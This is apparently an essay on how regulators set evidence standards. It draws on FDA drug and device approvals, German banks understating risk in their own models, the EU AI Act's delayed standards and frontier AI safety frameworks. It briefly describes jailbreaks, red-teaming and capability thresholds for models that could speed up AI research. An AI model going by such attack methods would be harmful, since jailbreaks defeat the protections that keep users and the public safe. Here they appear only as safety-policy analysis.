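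The third drug, a hormone treatment meant to prevent premature births, looks less like regulatory capture. The FDA told its maker to run more trials, held to that when the company formally disputed it, and approved the drug only after three rounds of review. Even after bargaining this hard, the FDA approved a drug that didn't work, or at least one whose benefit couldn't be confirmed. The follow-up trial failed in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

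### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking offers a much better comparison than drug approval, where nobody can run the same application through both a negotiated standard and a prescribed one. An internal model is a bank's own risk model, approved by its supervisor, that helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It is expensive, so banks generally want to hold less.

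The international rules known as Basel II reached Germany in 2007 and gave banks two options. Under the standard approach, a €10 million unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating counts in full. At the basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs €800,000 of capital. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a weight. (In the advanced version, the bank also estimates such things as how much it would lose in a default.)

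Suppose the bank puts the probability at 0.38% and uses the regulators' standard values for everything else. The loan then counts as about €6.1 million and needs about €490,000 of capital. If the bank lowers its estimate by a quarter, to 0.285%, the requirement falls to about €424,000. Across a large bank's loans, small changes like this add up to a lot of money.

The supervisors' formal requirements were strict. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years, the supervisor examined it before approving it, and the bank then had to check it every year against actual defaults. Because examining every model took time, banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans under approved models and others still under the standard formula, and it reported default estimates for both.

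Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. One bank's loan to the company might already be under an approved model while another bank's was still waiting. Both banks were estimating the same thing, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by reporting a lower number. Estimates under approved models were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

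Borrowers under the approved models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the lower estimates. The same banks' estimates for loans still under the standard formula showed no such bias. If the models had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they held against those loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, so they seem to have known about the risk when they set rates.

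The gap was wider where a lower estimate was worth more, such as at banks short of capital, and under the advanced version of the approach, which left more to the bank. The bias was worst for loans made after the reform, while estimates for existing loans barely changed when those loans moved to the new approach. Without alleging fraud, Behn and colleagues argue that the bias arose because a bank had less reason to look for bad news about its borrowers once an estimate determined how much capital it needed.

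The financial crisis at the start of the study period, when many models failed, can't explain why two banks disagreed about the same borrower in the same year. The bias also lasted through the recovery until the data ended in 2012. Supervisors approved the models with the best track records first, which should have made their estimates more accurate. The study doesn't settle whether the reform was bad overall, because banks that chose the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and some of that extra lending may have been useful.

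American data suggest a similar conclusion, though on a narrower question. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large loans that several banks had made jointly between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk with the median among the banks sharing the loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. At the extremes the gap reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third.

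This comparison only sets banks against each other, so it can't show whether any bank was right or what a standard formula would have produced. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates didn't yet affect their capital. Some banks also reported more risk than their peers, which one wouldn't expect if they were all lowering their estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found wide disagreement among nine large US banks, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low.

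The two main studies also use the same capital formula to explain opposite patterns. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a risk estimate saves the most capital there, and Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting among safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a bank must cut its estimate further for a risky borrower to save the same amount, and they found that a shortage of capital mattered more for risky borrowers. The studies measured different things, so their findings may both be correct. But because the motive to save capital can explain either pattern, each pattern is weaker evidence of that motive than it appears. The German comparison of the same borrower under two regimes is stronger evidence.

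Developers can weaken an evidence standard without persuading regulators to relax it, if they build the measurement tools themselves and regulators can't fully check them. Banks reduced the capital they had to hold this way, using their own risk models. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors couldn't fully check them. Regulators later limited how much capital a bank could save by using its own model.

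The standard formula also had a flaw, because it was based on older rules that required banks to hold the same capital against loans to safe and risky companies. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to a risky company, which is why regulators allowed internal models.

### Who writes the common standard?

In Europe, private standards bodies do much of the writing of public standards, including those that might fix any problems caused by private bargaining by applying to everyone. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

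For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who claimed to take part in the committee, because the committee publishes no list of members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

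These figures come from a partial and probably lopsided sample. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the committee at more than 300 experts. If it has exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 26% to 78%, depending on who the members outside the sample are. Consultants may also be more likely than trade unionists to mention such work on LinkedIn. But the European Commission told the campaigners that industry was in the majority, and defended this as normal for highly technical standards.

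A large company can gain more influence on a standards committee than one seat would give it. National standards bodies send delegations, and a company with offices in several countries can join several. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients. Committees often start without a draft, so a company with an internal policy can offer that as the first one. If the committee adopts most of it, the company will have to change little to comply.

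The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. That preference would help explain why European AI standards may end up describing procedures without setting pass marks. It doesn't prove the cause, since standards committees tend to specify procedures anyway.

Standard-setting is subject to some public supervision. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting, although the standards bodies' code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. After the campaigners complained, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without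 voting or drafting. It can deny legal effect to a finished standard, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it also said it had no documents showing which organisations the experts work for.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, counting the committee members with ties to the companies shows only that the companies had an opportunity to influence the committee. To show capture, someone would have to identify a requirement that the public interest called for, show that the committee weakened it, and trace the change to the companies. Outsiders would find this almost impossible because of the same secrecy that makes people suspicious.

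A committee has some protection that a private negotiation lacks because it includes companies with different interests. A medical device maker with a thoroughly tested product may object to a rule that would let a competitor's poorly tested product through. This helps less when the companies all want the same thing. Companies also have more to gain in total from weakening a common standard. If a weaker test saves each company $2 million, that is all a company can gain by negotiating the test for itself, but 50 companies gain $100 million if a committee adopts it. A mistake in the common standard also applies to every product in the class.

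### Capture, learning and gaming

When a product passes on surprisingly thin evidence, the regulator may have relaxed its requirements for a good scientific reason or because the company pressured it. Or the requirements may not have changed, and the company found a way to meet them without achieving their purpose. Volkswagen's emissions software is a clear case of such gaming, since the Environmental Protection Agency had not agreed to let diesel cars pollute more.

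The German banks also seem mostly to have been gaming the rules, but over time that can become hard to distinguish from persuading supervisors to lower the bar. The banks were supposed to correct their models when the estimates didn't match actual defaults, and the mismatch was there every year. Perhaps supervisors couldn't see it in any single model. If they could and kept approving the models anyway, they couldn't plead ignorance, and we would want to know who had persuaded them to wait.

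Learning and capture are harder to tell apart, because a company trying to influence a regulator will make scientific arguments, some of which will be right. Timing is one clue, because a regulator that adopts a new measure before it knows the results can't be choosing the measure to fit them. With Aduhelm, the FDA adopted the plaque measure after it knew that the drug reduced plaques but had failed to convince two groups of experts on any other measure. The decision could still have been correct, but it received less outside scrutiny than usual when it needed more.

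The FDA has also made decisions that went against companies. It agreed in writing to a surrogate endpoint with Amarin, then dropped the endpoint after the company had met it. An agency that simply did what drug companies wanted would not have done that. The two cases involved different parts of the FDA and different diseases, so one doesn't offset the other. Together they suggest that case-by-case agreement makes the bar less predictable and can either raise or lower it.

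Dissent inside the agency is probably the most useful signal, provided the dissenters took no part in the negotiations. The statisticians' objections to Aduhelm are a large part of why outsiders could see that something was wrong. The statisticians belonged to a separate office whose director could put a disagreement on the record but could not veto the approval, which went ahead.

Some people would go further and separate the staff who advise a company from the staff who decide on its application. In 2019 the European Ombudsman urged the European Medicines Agency to do this as far as possible when it appoints experts to assess a medicine. This would weaken the pull of shared commitment, since the assessors would have no advice of their own to defend. But if a company can't count on the assessors to respect the advisers' guidance, that guidance is less useful, and the agency loses some of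 the benefit that Henry and Ottaviani found in a bar the regulator can promise to keep. A small AI agency might also struggle to find two sets of people who understand the same model.

A second opinion from colleagues takes fewer resources. In late 2022 Congress told the FDA to create a council of senior officials to keep its accelerated approvals consistent. The council met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report on its work. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council, so that a review team with a controversial drug couldn't avoid it. The FDA disagreed and had not carried out the recommendation when the office closed it in May 2026.

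The FDA did carry out the other recommendation, to keep proper records of meetings with companies. The inspector general's staff had found only five meetings documented in Aduhelm's official file for the year of the working group, while Congress counted at least 40 that year. A full record would let an inspector see who attended, who stopped being invited and when the standard changed, though it wouldn't stop reviewers from growing too close to a company.

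When a company builds the measuring instrument itself, records don't help much, and a supervisor needs a second measurement of the same risk. Banks that share a loan provide one without meaning to. An AI regulator could do something similar by having two or three laboratories test the same model without seeing each other's results. Someone other than the developer would need to pay the laboratories and give them their next assignment.

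## How does each approach handle a capability nobody has tested before?

Testing by a second laboratory can show that a developer measured a risk badly, but it won't find a risk that nobody has thought to measure. Two laboratories could both pass an insulin-dosing model that has also started adjusting blood thinners, because neither tests for bleeding. Someone has to notice that the product has changed, work out what could go wrong and design another test. A prescribed standard must then be revised for every company, whereas reviewers under a negotiated standard can ask for a trial of the blood-thinner doses, provided they know that the model recommends them.

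### How fast a fixed test wears out

When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best AI model answered 8% of its questions correctly. The questions cover many academic disciplines and are hard even for specialists. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

These figures somewhat overstate the underlying progress. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, and the exam's makers had thrown out questions that leading models could already answer, which kept the early scores low. But the exam would still have been a poor basis for regulation. If a regulator had decided in early 2025 to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 30%, the rule would have applied to no model at first and probably to every leading model by late 2026, without helping the regulator tell which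 were more dangerous.

Over those 22 months, the odds of a correct answer rose about 33-fold. At that rate, the best score would take about 28 months to go from 10% to 90%, roughly the range in which a test can separate good models from better ones. Two scores are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that even a very hard test of ability may be useful for only a little over two years.

Tests of harm can stay valid longer than tests of ability. An insulin overdose is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2025, so a limit on dangerous doses doesn't go out of date when models improve. A fixed standard goes out of date fastest when it uses ability as a stand-in for danger, or when models start doing things its writers never considered.

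### Europe's late standards

The European Commission asked for harmonised standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one took legal effect 41 months later. If models had scored 8% on an exam like Phan and colleagues' at the start of that period and improved at the rate just described, they would have scored 98% by the end.

Much of that time goes into reaching agreement. After the Commission requests a standard, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes a draft. National standards bodies and other interested parties can then comment on the draft during the Enquiry stage. The national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote on the revised text before it is published. The Commission then checks the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption of compliance applies only after this citation.

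The standards were due by August 2025, but adamleonsmith, a newsletter that follows the work, reported that they had slipped to 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the Formal Vote for drafts that did well at the Enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they save the Enquiry comments for the next version. A company could therefore be following a standard with known faults that won't be corrected until then.

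The first standard approved was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October. It sets out how companies should organise their work over an AI system's life, including how they manage risks, data quality and human oversight. Rules of this kind go out of date slowly, because a company can apply the same procedure to a capability that didn't exist when the committee wrote it. But the company still decides what to test and what counts as a pass. The separate standard on risk management was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for its Enquiry.

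The law's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a law postponing them. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for outside assessment. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. AI built into products such as medical devices and toys has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

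The EU could legally have kept the old date, because companies can comply without harmonised standards. But doing so is expensive when nobody knows what the authorities will accept, and small companies would have found it hardest. The law firm Cooley calls the missing standards the main reason for postponing the first group of requirements. In practice, the late standards delayed protection for the people the law was meant to cover.

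The Commission had proposed a more flexible start date. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the requirements for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support for complying, and in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Under the flexible date, faster work by the committee could have made the law apply sooner, so the companies on the committee would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but the requirements could start before all the standards are ready.

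### The price of going first

Medical devices provide some evidence on whether regulators do better once they have written down their criteria. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves. The first device of a new type spent 34% longer in review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, a slight advantage for the first drug of its type.

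One possible explanation is that reviewers need time to understand new technology. Stern could test this on 183 heart devices because the FDA sometimes opens a new category for a familiar technology. For example, the agency approved its first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned versions into new categories, although reviewers understood defibrillators by then. In general, the first device in a new category took five to seven months longer, even after Stern allowed for whether the technology itself was new.

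Stern concludes that technological novelty has little to do with the delay, but the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The heart devices fell into only eight broad technologies, so there were few pioneering devices to study, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an extra ten-month delay for new technology.

The other explanation is that neither the company nor the FDA knows what a good application should contain. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which includes an earlier version of the study, Stern examined four guidance documents that set out how the FDA would evaluate nine categories of heart device. The table shows average approval times before and after the FDA published the guidance.

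| Device | Guidance published | Months before | Months after | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Ablation catheters | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Stern then compared these devices with similar ones that never got guidance, and estimated that publication cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

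Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, so a few unusually quick reviews could account for much of the difference. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and may have picked those it already understood well. If slow applications from the later period were still pending when Stern collected the data, the later group would look faster than it was. Faster approvals also aren't necessarily better ones. Still, approval times fell for all four groups of devices, and the comparison with similar devices makes it less likely that the FDA was just getting faster in general.

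The FDA couldn't publish its criteria for drug-eluting stents, tiny tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, when the first application arrived in 2002. There was no earlier approval to copy, so the first company and the agency had to work out together what evidence was needed. By the time the FDA issued guidance in 2008, it had received applications for five different stents and approved four. Reviewers had learned enough from these to write down what they wanted, and by Kaplow's break-even reasoning it was worth doing so for the companies still to come.

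Stern's findings therefore support negotiating the evidence standard for the first product and setting common rules for later ones, but only indirectly, because the study didn't compare negotiated standards with prescribed ones. FDA guidance is not binding, and every company in the data, early or late, went through an individual review.

This order also makes the pioneer pay for information that its rivals get for free. Stern found that small private companies made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. The samples were small, but a company short of money has an obvious reason to let someone else go first.

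Regulators can ease the requirements for everyone once a type of device is well understood. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA did this for some established devices but not for others. The study found that deregulation led to more and better new technologies, especially from smaller companies and those with less experience of regulation. In a March 2026 final order, the FDA (2026) moved two types of device that help doctors diagnose skin cancer out of its highest-risk class and placed them under special controls.

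### An eye examination without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is easier to treat when caught early, but many patients don't see an eye specialist in time. IDx, a company in Iowa, built software called IDx-DR that examines photographs of both eyes and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. A clinic can act on the result without a specialist looking at the pictures. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the FDA allowed on the market.

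IDx's software fitted no existing class of device, so the company used a procedure called De Novo, in which the FDA decides on one new product and writes special controls for the ones that follow. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives two targets. The software had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (specificity). The FDA says the targets reflected expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements". It doesn't explain how they were chosen or what IDx had asked for, but a target fixed before the trial can't have been picked to fit the results.

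IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed their eyes had no experience of imaging eyes and got four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. This design tested the product's new capability, which was working in an ordinary clinic with inexperienced staff. A trial with expert photographers in an eye hospital might have produced better scores, but it would have revealed little about that capability.

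Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 819 had results that IDx could fully analyse.

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9% to 93.1% |

IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, four more than it needed to meet the sensitivity target. It would have failed under the rule for glucose sensors, which requires the lower confidence bound to meet the target, because it would have had to detect about 177. The FDA also calculated that in the worst case, if all 35 patients with incomplete expert grading had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target.

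The software missed mostly less serious cases. It found every patient with more advanced retinopathy on the experts' scale, but missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA reasoned that the disease usually progresses slowly, so later screenings could catch what the software had missed. A fixed pass mark for medical imaging in general could hardly have taken this into account.

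The special controls made much of the trial's method mandatory for later makers. Makers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the software in the conditions where clinics will use it, and measure how much the results vary with the camera and the person operating it. They must also provide a training programme and test whether it works. The controls don't include the 85% or 82.5% figures, so the next company knows what to measure but still has to persuade the FDA that its results are good enough.

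The FDA soon cleared others, including Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020. Innolitics' *K203629 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc* describes a new version of IDx-DR that the agency cleared in June 2021, and refers to the original trial for the main clinical data. Another competitor won clearance for the same use with the same model of camera in November 2022, according to Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc*. The agency included the controls in its 2018 decision but didn't publish them in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, until January 2022, in *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022).

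The new class is limited too, because it covers only software that looks for diseases of the retina. If IDx-DR learned to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from the same photographs, it would fall outside the class, and the company and the FDA would have to work out from the beginning what evidence to require for that use.

### Agreeing on an update before it exists

Most changes to AI software are smaller than that. A company may want to retrain its model on more patients or make it work with a different camera. If such a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company ordinarily needs a new application. The special controls for retinal software require each maker to write a protocol that defines which changes are large enough that they could have this effect.

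A predetermined change control plan goes further, because it covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

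The FDA reviews the plan as part of an ordinary application for the device. If it authorises the plan, the company runs the agreed tests itself each time it makes a planned change and records the results. If a new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The standard is negotiated for a product that doesn't exist yet, but for the company it works like a prescribed one, because the tests and pass marks are fixed before the update is ready.

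The pass mark needs careful definition because small permitted declines can add up. Suppose a plan for retinal software lets each update's sensitivity fall up to two percentage points below the previous version's. Two updates could then pass and still lower sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.4%, which is below the original target. The plan can prevent this by comparing every update with the version that the FDA reviewed, or by setting a minimum sensitivity for all updates. It also needs a supply of new test patients, because a company that tests ten updates on the same photographs will gradually learn which changes suit those photographs, just as developers tune their models to a known benchmark.

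These plans are useful for changes that a company can describe in advance. FDA guidance requires the changes to be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan could cover retinal photographs from a new camera, but it could not let the company release whatever the next round of training produces. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't say beforehand what a larger version will be able to do. It could still agree with the regulator on tests to run after each round of training, and on which results would require another review, but the tests would cover only the abilities that both sides had thought of.

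### A product without clear edges

IDx-DR does one job with one model of camera, so the FDA knew what it was approving. A frontier model is harder to define as a product, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation fits it poorly. A company that builds a service on the model can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make the model more dangerous. If every such change creates a new product, the regulator will get more applications than it can handle, but if none does, a company can get a harmless version approved and then sell something quite different.

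Learning from experience is also harder with AI models than with drugs. Reports of a drug's side effects from different hospitals all concern the same molecule, so the regulator can add them up. Reports about an AI model may concern dozens of versions with different tools and filters. An incident with one version might reveal a danger in all of them, or only a fault in the way one company set it up.

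Even the timing of approval is unclear. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve some work before release, such as a large training run.

Their second objection is that the harms of frontier AI are harder to anticipate than those of drugs. Drug reviewers can't foresee everything, but they know, for example, that medicines often damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what it leads to. With frontier AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, only partly helps, because testers mostly try things they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress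 tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

They don't conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. American drug regulation also started with weaker powers. From 1906 the government could remove dangerous drugs from the market, but drug companies didn't need its approval before selling a new medicine until the 1930s and didn't have to prove that a medicine worked until 1962. Each step relied on advances in pharmacology or statistics, and some followed a crisis. Reporting requirements and voluntary tests for AI might produce the knowledge a stricter regime would need.

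A regulator that approves a new kind of AI model on limited evidence, expecting to learn the rest later, would need some way to make sure the developer does the work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

### Which approach copes worse?

Defining the product is difficult under both approaches, but at different points in the supply chain. A prescribed standard has to specify in advance which models it covers, and any simple criterion, such as training compute, will include some harmless models and exclude some dangerous ones. A regulator negotiating with one developer can define the product for that particular model, including which tools and filters are part of it.

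But this takes time that the regulator won't have once other companies start modifying the model. If they release 2,000 modified versions a year and each takes 100 hours to review, the regulator needs about 120 full-time reviewers for these alone. Covering so many products is only practical with a common rule for which modifications need new tests and which tests they need.

Uncertainty about harms is a bigger problem for prescribed standards than for negotiated ones. Suppose a new model has ten serious hazards, and a prescribed test written two years ago covers seven of them. Under a negotiated standard, reviewers who examine the model and find two of the other three can ask for evidence about nine. Under the prescribed standard, a model that passes the test may look safer than it is. Neither approach catches the tenth hazard, because nobody has thought of it.

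Negotiation loses its advantage if the developer persuades reviewers to drop two of the hazards on their list, and it does worse than the old test if they drop three. This is more likely with a new capability than a familiar one, because without an accepted way to measure a danger, reviewers have little basis for disputing a confident developer who has spent a year with the model. For new capabilities, the case for negotiation therefore depends on reviewers finding more hazards than the developer can persuade them to drop.

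A negotiated standard is also harder for a regulator to keep to when the capability is new. The FDA rescinded its agreement with Amarin because the science changed during the trial, and the science of AI changes much faster than that of heart disease. A regulator could protect itself with a broad right to reopen the agreement. But a broader right makes the agreement worth less to the developer, who then has less reason to pay for evidence that the regulator may later reject.

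Device regulators negotiate first and write the rule afterwards, an approach that depends on having time between the first product and the second. In Stern's data, the first device of a new type was alone on the market for an average of 3.8 years. The FDA took about six years to write its guidance on drug-eluting stents. Rival AI developers often match a new capability within months, so several could be negotiating over it before any regulator has learned enough from the first to write a rule for the rest. The regulator could have a rule in place sooner by publishing a provisional test soon after the first decision and correcting it as evidence comes in, much as CEN and CENELEC now leave some comments on a standard for its second edition.

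Learning by experience also depends on surviving the first mistakes. If IDx-DR misses a patient's eye disease, the patient will probably have another examination before going blind. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience may not work for the most severe risks of frontier AI, because a catastrophe could be irreversible. They add that those risks may call for stricter regulation from the start.

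## What sets the evidence bar for frontier AI models today?

Developers mostly set the evidence bar themselves. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to get regulatory approval before releasing one. Each leading company publishes a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Laws in Europe, California and New York build on these frameworks, largely by requiring companies to disclose and follow them.

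### From a threat to a safeguard

A framework starts with a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe. One threat in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that somebody with only an undergraduate science degree could use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The company turns this threat into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for further safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can give such people significant help with a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

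Anthropic then tests its models to judge whether they have reached the threshold. For models that have, it runs extra software to block dangerous exchanges and limits which customers can get an exemption. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into doing what it should refuse. It also guards the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the other protections.

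Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that should go off before a model reaches a critical level, since the company doesn't run its full assessment on every version. When a model sets off an alert, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level. It may then add safeguards, or move the alert threshold if it thinks the model is still far from that level. Once a model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. An internal body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model to the public.

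OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself.

Unlike China's standard, none of the three companies' policies fixes tests and pass marks in advance. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer, relying on tests specified beforehand and run every three months, with a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger level. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the danger level. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed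 too often for its board to approve them in advance. This is better evidence than a theoretical objection, because Anthropic had tried fixed tests. But a company also has a commercial reason to prefer an argument, which is easier to adjust than a pass mark when a product is ready to ship.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It reasons that if careful companies pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace.

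Similarly, when Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. If they do, its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 10%, the total risk grows 2.6-fold. Anthropic tries to limit this kind of reasoning. When the reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report.

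### One threshold, part by part

All three companies have a threshold for models that speed up AI research. They worry that such a model could lead to every other dangerous capability before anyone is prepared. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its researchers, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The table separates what the policy specifies from what the company has to judge.

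| Part of the threshold | What the policy fixes | What Anthropic judges |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Whether the models are a full substitute |
| Faster progress | Twice the baseline rate | How to measure progress across many capabilities |
| The baseline | Both the expected rate without significant AI help and the fastest rate seen without it over at least three model generations | How fast progress would have been without AI |
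| The cause | No number | Whether AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling |
| The trend | No number | Whether it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |
| Timing | Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling | How far ahead to look, and how sure to be |

The rate of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two ninefold gains in a year, which multiply to 81-fold.

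Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold still depends heavily on the baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. With a ninefold baseline, that would be a gain of about 76-fold, just short of the threshold. If the right baseline were 8.5-fold, the same gain would give a factor of 2.02, and Anthropic would have crossed it. The factor rests on an estimated baseline because nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

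Anthropic has also had to rewrite the definition. The February version was unclear about whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so the company clarified this in April. In July it added that the threshold doesn't apply if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

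Other companies set different thresholds, so two companies with identical evidence could reach different conclusions. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to one-fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. A threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of this part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it was substantial. This comparison leaves out OpenAI's lower threshold, High, which covers a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

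### A threshold met by expectation

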